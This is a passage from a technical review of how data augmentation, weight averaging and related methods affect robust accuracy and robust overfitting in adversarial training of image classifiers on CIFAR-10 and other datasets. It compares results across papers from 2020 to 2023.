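Only new photographs clearly raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues added the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images from Carmon and colleagues, it reached 59.8%, 6.5 points above early stopping alone. The smoothed accuracy curve stayed fairly flat late in training, so there was no severe robust overfitting.

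However, robust accuracy was unstable, varying by almost 10 points between epochs even after the training error had levelled off. Its average over the last five epochs was 52.9%, no better than early stopping without the extra images. Choosing a good checkpoint was as important as before, but the purpose was now to avoid a bad epoch rather than a steady decline.

Rice and colleagues chose the 59.8% checkpoint by its test accuracy, which fluctuated between checkpoints, so the gain could be partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, given later tests by Gowal and colleagues. They chose checkpoints on held-out images, trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with each dataset, and evaluated the models under AA+MT. The same 500,000 images raised average robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%, with a standard deviation between runs of only about a quarter of a point.

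They also found that the choice of images mattered. When they selected images from 80 Million Tiny Images with their own classifier, 200,000 images gave 57.29%, 500,000 gave 59.12%, and a million gave 58.89%. Doubling the set from 500,000 to a million thus made no difference beyond the usual variation between runs, probably because the additional images were less relevant to the ten classes. With the images of Carmon and colleagues, lowering the share of original images in each batch from 50% to 30% added almost a percentage point.

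### Other augmentations and a method that raised the peak

Later papers often cite Gowal and colleagues alongside Rice and colleagues as evidence that augmentation fails. They didn't test Cutout or mixup themselves, but relied on the earlier results and tried other methods. Like AutoAugment, RandAugment applies distortions such as rotations and colour changes, while AugMix blends several distorted versions of the same image. Colour jitter randomly shifts brightness, contrast and hue. These are their results for a WRN-28-10 under AA+MT:

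| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| AutoAugment | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| RandAugment | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| AugMix | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| Pad-and-crop, flips, one image in five turned grey | 51.49% | 58.70% |
| The same with the strongest colour jitter | 49.51% | 57.20% |

The loss from RandAugment is large, but when training on CIFAR-10 alone, the loss from AutoAugment is less than twice the standard deviation between baseline runs. Gowal and colleagues used the default settings, which were mainly tuned for ordinary training on ImageNet, and acknowledged that the methods would need further tuning to be competitive. Their experiment therefore shows that recipes from ordinary training don't transfer directly, but it doesn't rule out a version that works. Turning some images grey helped slightly, by 0.69 points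 without the extra images and 0.29 with them.

Wu and colleagues tested Cutout and mixup, and again neither beat early stopping. They took the Cutout patch length of 14 and the mixup α of 1.4 from Rice and colleagues, so the two results aren't fully independent. Their test confirms the earlier result but doesn't extend the search for better settings.

Their own method, adversarial weight perturbation, did raise the peak. They had noticed that the gap between training and test robustness was smaller when small changes to the network's parameters w barely changed its loss. So they trained for that property directly:

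$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\rho(w+v)$$

Here ρ is the average loss on attacked images, and v is a change to the parameters, limited in each layer l to a small fraction γ of that layer's size. At each training step, PGD first perturbs the images. A second attack then shifts the parameters in the direction that most increases the loss of the whole batch. Training computes its update at the shifted parameters, applies it, and removes the shift. The extra work adds about 8% to training time.

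With γ = 0.005, the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 52.79% to 55.39%. In a related run with γ = 0.01, the network finished at 54.73%, about 10 points above ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the method raised TRADES on a larger network from 53.08% to 56.17%. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% with TRADES, a very large network, a different activation function and weight averaging. Both groups used only random crops and flips as augmentation, so the large gains of 2020 on the original images came from changes to training and the network.

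### Pad-and-crop does work

The baseline in all these experiments already used pad-and-crop, so these failures don't show that data augmentation is useless in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that pad-and-crop alone raised robust accuracy by more than 11 points over no augmentation. They stopped training early, so pad-and-crop raised the peak and didn't just reduce the later decline. With weight averaging, which made the unaugmented network much more robust, pad-and-crop still raised robust accuracy from 49.74% to 54.44%.

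Random crops and flips change an image only slightly, but the number of versions they produce helps explain why they matter. Padding a 32×32 image by 4 pixels on each side allows 9 × 9 = 81 crop positions, and flips double that number. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs. Without augmentation, the attack starts from the same 50,000 images in every epoch, whereas with crops alone each version of an image comes up only about five times. Nearly everything that researchers added to crops and flips in 2020 failed.

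### Too much regularization?

Rice and colleagues suggested that the added augmentations were either too weak or too strong. Regularization makes it harder for a network to fit its training images too exactly, in the hope that it will do better on new ones. A small patch or a low α regularized the network too little to prevent robust overfitting, while a large patch or a high α "over-regularized" it, so that it no longer learned its training images well enough and its test accuracy suffered too.

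Adversarial training leaves little room to make training images harder, because attacked images are already hard to fit. In ordinary training, networks can often fit every training image. The ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues trained adversarially correctly classified only about 60% of its training images under attack when early stopping would have ended training. By epoch 200, it correctly classified 84% of training images under attack, but 43% of test images.

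Several other results support this explanation:

- With the strongest parameter penalties, robust accuracy was the same on training and test images, but both figures were poor. The gap had disappeared because the network had failed to learn.
- Wider networks, which can fit more, had higher peaks.
- In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix all did more harm when the extra photographs were present. The loss from AutoAugment, for example, grew from 0.43 to 1.84 points. This is what one would expect if the photographs had already reduced overfitting, leaving mainly the cost of making the images harder.

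Still, this explanation doesn't account for the lack of a useful setting between too weak and too strong. Even at its best patch length, Cutout left some robust overfitting, so the network was not simply over-regularized. Adversarial weight perturbation is also a form of regularization, yet it raised peak robust accuracy. It can also be too strong, though. At γ = 0.02, the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both sets. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small perturbations improve the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduce it, and attributed most of the method's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting.

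Evaluating the augmentations with early stopping may also have hidden some of their value. Early stopping keeps a single checkpoint, so a method that holds robust accuracy steady for many epochs has no advantage over one that briefly reaches the same peak and then declines. Weight averaging, which averages the parameters over many training steps, can benefit from such a steady period, as Rebuffi and colleagues showed in 2021 when they combined it with CutMix.

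## 2021: how weight averaging made augmentation help

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's parameters alongside the one that training updates. After every training step, the copy moves slightly towards the current parameters:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

θ stands for the current parameters, θ' for the running average, and the decay rate τ is a number just below 1. In the simplest version, training ignores θ', and only the evaluation uses it in place of θ. The method takes memory for one more copy of the network but needs no extra attacks, so it adds very little to the cost of adversarial training.

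Writing out the update over many steps shows how far back the average reaches:

$$\theta'_t = (1-\tau)\big(\theta_t + \tau\,\theta_{t-1} + \tau^2\,\theta_{t-2} + \dots\big)$$

A checkpoint's weight in the average is multiplied by τ at every step, so after 1/(1 − τ) steps it has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. An epoch of 50,000 images in batches of 512 has about 98 steps, so the average spans roughly ten epochs with τ = 0.999 (1,000 steps) and less than an epoch and a half with τ = 0.9925 (about 133 steps).

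The weight average mainly reflected the last ten epochs or so, a short span in a 400-epoch run. Rebuffi and colleagues dropped the learning rate two thirds of the way through, which left about 13,000 steps. By the end, the average contained almost nothing from the checkpoints before the drop, when robust overfitting had not yet set in. So with pad-and-crop, the averaged network's robust accuracy also declined after the drop, though more slowly.

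### Averaging with pad-and-crop alone

Weight averaging was already common in ordinary training, and three groups applied it to adversarial training in September and October 2020. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2020) treated it as a form of ensemble that needs less compute. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and often does better than any one of them, but training each network adversarially takes a lot of compute. The attack must also target either one network or the whole ensemble. Perturbations aimed at one network are too weak against the ensemble, and those aimed at the ensemble train each network poorly and make the networks more alike. Averaging the parameters of a single run avoids both the extra compute and the choice of target. In the paper's version, the average also replaces the training network at the end of every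 epoch, so the next epoch's attacks start from the averaged network.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with distillation, which trains a network to match the output probabilities of other trained networks. They measured gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy across five datasets and several training methods. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from averaging. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) cautions that the effect of averaging on robust overfitting may depend strongly on the decay rate and on the epoch at which averaging starts.

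Gowal and colleagues tested weight averaging on its own. The best decay rate, 0.9975, raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy under AA+MT from 50.80% to 52.31%. At their batch size of 128, that average spans 400 steps, or about one epoch. The averaged network also kept its higher robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, which made early stopping less likely to miss the peak. However, they compared AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix on networks without averaging, so they did not measure the effect of combining averaging with these augmentations.

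### Equally good checkpoints with different errors

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that averaging helps most when robust accuracy stays level from one checkpoint to the next. Their reasoning relies on the link to ensembles. Suppose the checkpoints θᵢ lie so close together that the network's scores f change almost linearly with the parameters between them. With J for the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters,

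$$f(\theta_i,x)\;\approx\; f(\theta',x)+J\,(\theta_i-\theta')$$

Now average both sides over the checkpoints, using the same weights wᵢ that produced θ'. The differences θᵢ − θ' cancel, because θ' is the average of the θᵢ, which leaves

$$\sum_i w_i\,f(\theta_i,x)\;\approx\; f(\theta',x)$$

One network with averaged parameters thus gives nearly the same scores as an ensemble of hundreds of checkpoints. Ensembling helps when the checkpoints fail on different images, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. Robust overfitting hurts the ensemble by making some checkpoints less accurate. An augmentation that keeps robust accuracy from falling during training could therefore improve the averaged network even if it doesn't improve any single checkpoint.

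This argument relies on the assumption that the network is approximately linear in its parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues cite findings that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, but much of that work concerns changes to the input image. The approximation fails when checkpoints are far apart. Right after the learning rate drops, the average mixes very different parameters, and its robust accuracy dips for a while.

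### Testing the idea on training curves

To test the hypothesis, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and tracked its robust accuracy under PGD-40. With pad-and-crop, robust accuracy began to fall as soon as the learning rate dropped. With mixup, it stayed level, but its best value was well below the pad-and-crop peak, so mixup again did worse by the 2020 standard of comparing the best single checkpoints. The weight-averaged mixup network, however, improved until the end of training and overtook the weight-averaged pad-and-crop network, which slowly got worse.

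With CutMix, the best single checkpoint was about as robust as with pad-and-crop, robust accuracy then stayed level, and the weight-averaged network ended well above all the others. Cutout reached the same peak but then suffered from robust overfitting.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports how much averaging helped each augmentation under the stronger AA+MT evaluation. The gain was 0.78 points for pad-and-crop (from 53.66% to 54.44%), 2.05 for Cutout, 3.14 for CutMix with a fixed patch size, and up to 5.79 for mixup. Pad-and-crop and Cutout, the two augmentations that permit robust overfitting, gained least, as expected under the hypothesis.

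Varying the decay rate τ provides a second test, because a higher τ brings more old checkpoints into the average. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept improving up to τ = 0.999, the highest value tried. With pad-and-crop, it peaked at 0.9925 and then declined. At 0.9925, the average covers a little more than one epoch, enough to benefit from the variety among checkpoints. At 0.999, it covers ten epochs and includes too much of the decline in accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had also found that averaging over about one epoch worked best for pad-and-crop.

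This sweep shows that the main comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of CutMix. The pad-and-crop baseline of 54.44% used τ = 0.999, which suits CutMix but is too high for pad-and-crop. With its own best decay rate, the baseline would have been somewhat stronger.

### Evidence from ensembles

If weight averaging works as an ensemble, real ensembles should show the same pattern. Rebuffi and colleagues independently trained pairs of WRN-28-10 networks with early stopping and averaged their predictions. Two CutMix networks together reached 56.35% under AA+MT, 3.82 points more than one alone. Two pad-and-crop networks reached 55.69%. Rebuffi and colleagues compare this with 54.44% for a single network, but 54.44% is their figure for a weight-averaged network. A single network without weight averaging scored 53.66%, so the gain is 1.25 or 2.03 points, depending on the baseline. Either way,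 ensembling helped more with CutMix, which suggests that the CutMix networks' errors overlapped less.

These figures also imply that a single CutMix network without weight averaging reached about 52.5%, roughly a point below the equivalent pad-and-crop network. Weight averaging within one CutMix run gave 57.50%, more than the ensemble of two separate runs, and took about half as much training.

Averaging checkpoints from a single run might not help if they were too similar. To check this, Rebuffi and colleagues took three checkpoints from a run without averaging and compared their results image by image. The three had roughly the same robust accuracy but disagreed on many images. On average, each failed on 888 images that the other two classified correctly under attack, almost 9% of the 10,000-image test set.

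That count doesn't translate directly into a gain, because the evaluation attacked each checkpoint separately, whereas an attacker facing the averaged network can look for one perturbation that works against all of them. Rebuffi and colleagues also give no matching count for a pad-and-crop run, so the comparison shows that the checkpoints differ, but not that CutMix makes them differ more than pad-and-crop does.

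### Results the hypothesis doesn't explain

Averaging helped most without any augmentation, where it raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points, from 42.27% to 49.74%. This happened even though a network that sees the same 50,000 images in every epoch should be especially prone to robust overfitting. Averaging may also help while the learning rate is still high. Gowal and colleagues saw their averaged network reach about 50% robust accuracy under PGD-40 early in training, long before the usual peak. Early stopping could then have kept an averaged checkpoint from before robust accuracy declined.

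Weight averaging has had mixed results with extra photographs. The 500,000 pseudo-labeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images stop the steady decline in robust accuracy, so a long average should work well with them. Averaging raised robust accuracy with these images in the training curves of Rebuffi and colleagues. But in the 2020 experiments by Gowal and colleagues, its best setting added only 0.73 points, half the gain without the photographs. Setting τ = 0.999 left the network 1.25 points worse than no averaging. Their training run with photographs had only 19,500 steps, so an average over 1,000 steps covered a larger part of it, but they don't say whether this caused the weaker results.

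Chen and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They argue that weight averaging finds flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less, and that this narrows the gap between training and test robustness. Adversarial weight perturbation aims for flatness directly, and Gowal and colleagues suspected that the two methods overlap. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) also examines the link between flatness and robustness on new images. Both explanations can be true, but flatness alone doesn't explain why pairs of independently trained networks improved, since averaging their predictions leaves each network's parameters unchanged.

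### Results by network and dataset

Rebuffi and colleagues used weight averaging both with and without CutMix. CutMix raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured under AA+MT with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, for every network they tried.

| Network | Pad-and-crop, robust | CutMix, robust | Gain in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 points | −2.55 points |
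| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 points | −1.33 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.06 points | +1.77 points |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 2.96 points | +1.29 points |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.56 points | +2.00 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 points | +1.23 points |

The gain for the WRN-28-10 is far larger than the standard deviation over ten runs, which was 0.39 points with pad-and-crop and 0.24 with CutMix. For the WRN-70-16, CutMix reached 60.07%, which is 2.93 points above the previous best result without extra data, 57.14% from Gowal and colleagues. AutoAttack gave the same 60.07%, and its gradient-free component, Square Attack, found no further errors. This makes it unlikely that CutMix improved the result only by obscuring the gradients that attacks use.

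Clean accuracy rose for the Wide ResNets and fell for the smaller ResNets. CutMix makes attacked images even harder to fit, so the smaller ResNets probably lacked the capacity to classify both clean and attacked images well. Limited capacity may also have hurt augmentation's results in 2020, when Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and mixup on a ResNet-18.

Under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, robust accuracy rose from 72.56% to 76.12% for the WRN-28-10 and from 74.50% to 76.66% for the WRN-70-16. On other datasets, the gains under the ℓ∞ limit varied more:

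| Dataset | Network | Pad-and-crop, robust | CutMix, robust | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | +3.92 points |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | +6.11 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% | +0.42 points |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | +1.65 points |

The gain on SVHN is only half a point. Rebuffi and colleagues expected CutMix to suit this dataset poorly, because its photographs of house numbers often show several digits while the label refers to only one. A pasted patch can cover the labeled digit or bring in an unlabeled one. CutMix weights the two images' labels by area, so the combined label can then be badly wrong.

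### Why patches beat blends

On CIFAR-10, the largest gains over pad-and-crop came from four methods that cover or replace part of the image: Cutout, CutMix, RICAP (which assembles an image from four others) and SmoothMix (which pastes patches with soft edges). CutMix gained the most, at 3.06 points. The gain from mixup was only 0.91 points, even though mixup had prevented robust overfitting and Cutout had not. An augmentation therefore needs to reach high robust accuracy as well as keep it from falling, and mixup's was lower from the start.

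Rebuffi and colleagues varied the strength of each method. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels on a side in a 32-pixel image, which is 39% of the area if the patch lies fully inside. (The earlier version put the best Cutout length at 18.) mixup, by contrast, worked best at the weakest setting, α = 0.2, and robust accuracy fell as α increased. At α = 0.2, one of the two images has more than 90% of the weight in about two thirds of the blends. At α = 1.4, the value Rice and colleagues preferred, that share falls to about one in eight. Rebuffi and colleagues found small values better with or without weight averaging, which contradicts Rice and colleagues' result, and they don't explain the difference.

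So the network tolerates the loss of a large part of an image much better than an even blend of two whole images. Without weight averaging, the training curves showed the tradeoff that Rice and colleagues had described, with underfitting at a high α and robust overfitting at an α close to 0. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys low-level features, such as edges and textures, whereas patching preserves them within each region. This is especially plausible for attacked images. An even blend reduces an edge's contrast from 40 levels to 20 and adds details from a second image, but the attacker can still shift every value by 8 levels. Inside a CutMix patch, the edge keeps its full contrast.

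The suggestion remains a hypothesis, and the direct evidence for it is thin. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network with each of RandAugment's transformations separately, at two strengths, and compared its robust accuracy with the median over all of them. Three transformations stood out as harmful:

- Invert, which turns an image into its negative, cost 6.84 and 5.18 points.
- Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, cost 0.59 points at the lower strength and 4.20 at the higher.
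- Solarize, which inverts only the brightest values, cost 2.15 points at the lower strength but gained 0.49 at the higher.

These comparisons used only 1,024 held-out images, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance, and the evidence against Solarize is weak. Posterize fits the hypothesis, since it erases fine gradations. Invert, the most harmful of the three, fits less well, because inverting an image leaves its edges in place. The unnatural colours may cause the harm instead.

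With averaging, removing the three transformations raised the best RandAugment result from 55.46% to 56.51%. Adding CutMix brought it to 58.09%, slightly above CutMix alone. AutoAugment combined with pad-and-crop reached 55.68%. Both automatic methods thus beat the 54.44% baseline with averaging, after failing without it in 2020.

The earlier version offers a different explanation for CutMix's lead, based on variety. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 augmented images of each kind and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the rest of the same augmented set, using a measure of visual similarity computed from a neural network's features. The neighbour was a training image for 96% of mixup images, 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images. For photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the share was 30%, about the same as for test images. By this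 measure, CutMix images are the furthest of the three from the training set, though still much closer to it than new photographs are. The measure does not explain why Cutout beat mixup, since their shares are almost equal.

### CutMix with external photographs

CutMix and real photographs might be expected to add up, but their combined effect depended on the size of the network. The earlier version combined CutMix with the 500,000 photographs and averaging, again under AA+MT and the ℓ∞ limit:

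| Network | Photographs, pad-and-crop | Photographs, CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% |

CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point and raised the larger one's by 0.68. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the loss to capacity, since a small network can't fully use the photographs even before CutMix makes them harder. The losses in clean accuracy on the small ResNets fit this explanation. Under the ℓ2 limit, however, CutMix helped both networks, by 0.88 and 1.19 points, so how large a network must be to benefit from CutMix depends on the attack.

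The photographs helped much more than CutMix. Compared with pad-and-crop on the original images, CutMix added 3.06 points for the WRN-28-10, and the photographs added 8.61. For the WRN-70-16, the gains were 2.90 and 8.71 points. The comparison is rough because the runs with photographs also used larger batches and a different learning-rate schedule, but CutMix on the original 50,000 images gave only about a third of the gain from the photographs. In the earlier version of the paper, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to make up the difference with images from generative models, but they later moved that work to a separate paper.

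## Augmentations designed for adversarial training (from 2022)

Cutout, mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment were developed for ordinary training, where a network only has to fit clean images. Several groups have since designed augmentations for adversarial training or changed how it uses them. Their experiments also help show whether augmentation can raise robust accuracy by itself or needs weight averaging or a different loss.

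### A penalty on two attacked views

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, changed the loss. Their method makes two random augmented views of each image, T₁(x) and T₂(x), and attacks each one separately. The network then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2} L\big(\theta,\,T_i(x)+\delta_i,\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f\big(T_1(x)+\delta_1\big)\,\Big\|\,\hat f\big(T_2(x)+\delta_2\big)\Big)$$

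The first term is the usual adversarial loss, averaged over the two views. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two lists of class probabilities differ. The hat means the method doubles the scores before turning them into probabilities, because adversarially trained networks are rarely confident.

The penalty compares attacked views because the errors an attack causes depend on the image. In 77% of the successful attacks, the network predicted the wrong class that it had ranked highest on the clean image. That class gives information about the image beyond its label, and it should be the same in both views. The penalty on attacked views raised robust accuracy under PGD with 100 steps from 55.18% to 56.38%. A penalty on the unattacked views lowered it to 53.11%, although it raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01%.

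However, most of the improvement came from the augmentation. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 reached 44.86% with crops and flips, 49.95% with Cutout added, 55.18% with AutoAugment, and 56.38% with AutoAugment and the penalty. AutoAugment accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points, although in 2020 Gowal and colleagues found it slightly worse than pad-and-crop.

In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) repeated the AutoAugment experiment with the same training settings and traced much of the contradiction to the attack used for evaluation. Under AutoAttack, the AutoAugment network peaked at 49.15%, only 0.94 points above the pad-and-crop peak of 48.21%. On a much narrower network, WRN-34-1, AutoAugment was 2.5 points worse than pad-and-crop. Studies also use the name AutoAugment for different methods. Tack and colleagues include crops, flips and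 Cutout, as its inventors did, while earlier studies may have used only its colour and shape changes.

Under AutoAttack, there is also little evidence that the penalty itself helps. With AutoAugment and the penalty, the ResNet-18 of Tack and colleagues peaked at 49.05%, about the same as AutoAugment alone in the later experiment. Their baseline was 0.6 points weaker than that experiment's, so the penalty may have added about half a point, no more than the variation between runs. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) proposes a related self-supervised penalty.

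### Hardness and diversity

In 2020, Rice and colleagues had suspected that augmentations were either too weak to stop robust overfitting or too strong for the network to learn from. Li and Spratling separated the strength of an augmentation from its variety. They define its hardness for a network trained without augmentation:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

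The reference network had 46.93% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. Rotating the test images by 15 degrees lowered this to about 30%, for a hardness of 1.56. Covering an 11-pixel square or trimming 9 rows and columns had about the same hardness.

They give no single formula for diversity, but vary it in three ways while keeping the average hardness fixed:

- the number of transformations from which training picks one at random for each image;
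- the place where a transformation acts, for example a Cutout square that moves instead of always covering the same spot;
- the range of strengths around the same average.

As hardness increased, robust overfitting became milder. Some transformations at first improved both clean and robust accuracy. With further increases in hardness, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy still rose, and eventually both fell. The turning point depended on network size. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for the WRN-34-1 and 20 for a ResNet-18.

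Diversity had no comparable drawback. Drawing from more transformations, or moving the patch, raised both clean and robust accuracy at nearly every level of hardness. Widening the range of strengths raised clean accuracy for almost all transformations but clearly improved robust accuracy for only three. More diverse augmentation can therefore reduce robust overfitting without making the images too hard to learn.

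These experiments on single transformations have limits. They used PGD, which had overstated the benefit of AutoAugment. They also measured robust accuracy at the end of training, so they mainly describe the late decline rather than the peak. The hardness measure failed for some transformations. Removing nearly all colour made test images easier to attack, but training on such images was no better than training without augmentation.

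The measure adapts an earlier one from ordinary training, where *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) concluded that the best augmentations balance closeness to the original data against complexity. *AugMax* (2021) instead mixes random augmentations in the proportions that maximize the loss. Li and Spratling argue that maximizing hardness is a mistake in adversarial training because the attack already makes the images hard.

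### Cropshift and IDBH

Pad-and-crop produces little variety because the part it removes determines where the rest is placed. If it trims four columns from the left, the remaining image sits against the left edge. Cropshift, the replacement by Li and Spratling, trims a set total number of rows and columns and places the remaining rectangle anywhere on a black background. If both methods remove four rows and four columns, pad-and-crop can produce only four versions of the image. Cropshift can produce 625, because it can take the 28×28 piece from 25 positions and place it in 25 positions.

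The full scheme, Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH), applies up to four steps in order: a flip, Cropshift, one colour or shape change drawn from a list, and random erasing, which covers a rectangle of varying size and proportions. The settings were chosen for robust accuracy in a search over 80 combinations of strengths and probabilities. The weak and strong versions differ slightly in hardness.

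For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results under AutoAttack were:

| Augmentation | No averaging: best / end | Weight averaging: best / end |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.21% / 42.46% | 49.18% / 42.93% |
| Cutout | 49.18% / 47.75% | 50.18% / 48.76% |
| CutMix | 49.73% / 48.09% | 50.57% / 47.50% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% / 48.71% | 49.53% / 49.59% |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% / 48.94% | 51.73% / 49.88% |
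| IDBH, strong | 50.74% / 49.99% | 51.49% / 50.77% |

The better version of IDBH improved robust accuracy over pad-and-crop by 2.53 points without averaging and 2.55 points with it. IDBH therefore works without averaging, and its gain adds to the gain from averaging. Without averaging, the strong version also raised clean accuracy from 82.50% to 83.96%. On a WRN-34-10, IDBH raised robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83% without averaging.

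Li and Spratling present IDBH as the first augmentation to significantly beat the early-stopped baseline on its own. Their test is strict because it compares the final checkpoint of each augmented network with the best pad-and-crop checkpoint. If all methods stop early, Cutout and CutMix also beat pad-and-crop, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Those gains are less certain, because the three pad-and-crop runs had a standard deviation of 0.57 points and the best checkpoints were selected by PGD accuracy on the test set.

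Replacing Cropshift with a tuned pad-and-crop reduced IDBH's gain by 0.59 points, so Cropshift accounts for about a quarter of that gain. The 7-point gain on SVHN is not comparable to the others because the SVHN baseline used no augmentation.

### Separate normalization for simple and complex augmentations

In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) kept AutoAugment but changed how the network processes the augmented images. They argue that the added variety reduces overfitting, but that these images look less like test images, and the network has to work well on both. Replacing pad-and-crop with AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points for a ResNet-18 and 1.6 points for a WRN-34-10. They measured robust accuracy against the GAMA attack, which gives values about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than AutoAttack does.

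Their method, DAJAT, trains on a pad-and-crop copy of each image together with one to three AutoAugment copies. The copies share all the network's filters but not its batch normalization, which rescales each channel of features g:

$$\hat g=\gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and the network learns γ and β. At test time, running averages replace μ and σ. If training mixes ordinary photographs with strongly recoloured ones, averages taken over both fit neither group well. DAJAT therefore keeps one set of all four quantities for pad-and-crop images and another for AutoAugment images. It uses only the pad-and-crop set at test time, but the filters still learn from the AutoAugment images during training.

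In the trained WRN-34-10, the running averages of the two sets were fairly similar, while γ and β differed clearly in the early layers. Separating either the running averages or γ and β was enough for the method to work, and separating both worked best. With three AutoAugment copies, sharing a single set lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under GAMA from 51.81% to 43.57%, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

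DAJAT also includes a consistency penalty, applied to the unattacked copies. The penalty raised clean accuracy by about one point and barely changed robust accuracy. To save time, the attack takes two steps instead of ten, with a perturbation limit that grows during training. Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation keep this short attack stable.

Under AutoAttack, DAJAT with two AutoAugment copies reached 51.48% on a ResNet-18, compared with 49.67% for TRADES with weight averaging and weight perturbation. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 85.99% against 80.41%, and each epoch took slightly less time. But the baseline was still improving after 110 epochs, and with 200 it reached 51.45%, nearly matching DAJAT's robust accuracy while remaining 4 points behind in clean accuracy. With 200 epochs and more attack steps, DAJAT rose to 52.50%. DAJAT's gains were larger when there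 were few images per class. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 57.40% to 62.31%.

It remains unclear how much of DAJAT's robustness comes from the complex augmentation. The obvious control is to train on two pad-and-crop copies. Addepalli and colleagues report 49.88% accuracy for this control under the GAMA attack in one table and 51.30% in another. Replacing one of the copies with an AutoAugment copy gave 51.27%, which is 1.4 points above the lower figure but no better than the higher one. If the higher figure is right, the gain came from training on two copies, not from AutoAugment. Pairing pad-and-crop with Cutout, colour jitter or RandAugment also gave 51.0% to 51.4%, though these augmentations ranged from 44.7% to 50.1% on their own. AutoAugment's benefit to clean accuracy is better established, since it beat the second pad-and-crop copy by 1.67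 points in one table and 1.25 in the other.

### Policies learned during training

IDBH applies the same augmentation scheme to every image throughout training. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) trains a second network alongside the classifier to choose the augmentation for each image. For each image, this policy network outputs probabilities for the available flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erasures. AROID samples one of each, applies them, and generates an adversarial example from the result.

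The policy network learns from measures of vulnerability, affinity and diversity. Vulnerability is the increase in the classifier's loss when PGD attacks the augmented image. Affinity is the increase in loss that the augmentation alone causes in a fixed network trained on clean, unaugmented images. The policy maximizes vulnerability minus λ times affinity, which favors augmented images that are easy to attack but still recognizable. The diversity term penalizes very high or very low probabilities. Without it, the policy settled on a few transformations, and a ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 50.57% to 22.47%.

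Learning the policy took 9.5 GPU-hours for a ResNet-18, compared with 413 for the IDBH search. On a WRN-34-10, AROID raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.26% to 55.91%. Two larger networks with pad-and-crop reached only 52.46% and 52.98%, despite having over 40% more parameters, an increase roughly equal to AROID's maximum computational overhead.

As a control, a ResNet-18 was trained with transformations drawn uniformly from the same set. Its robust accuracy was 49.18%, about one point above pad-and-crop, but its clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. The learned policy added another 1.4 points of robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy above the pad-and-crop baseline. So variety alone helped somewhat, but the learned probabilities mattered more. They may not need to differ from image to image, because the fixed IDBH recipe reached 50.47% in the same comparison, only 0.1 points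 below the learned policy.

### Does augmentation help by itself?

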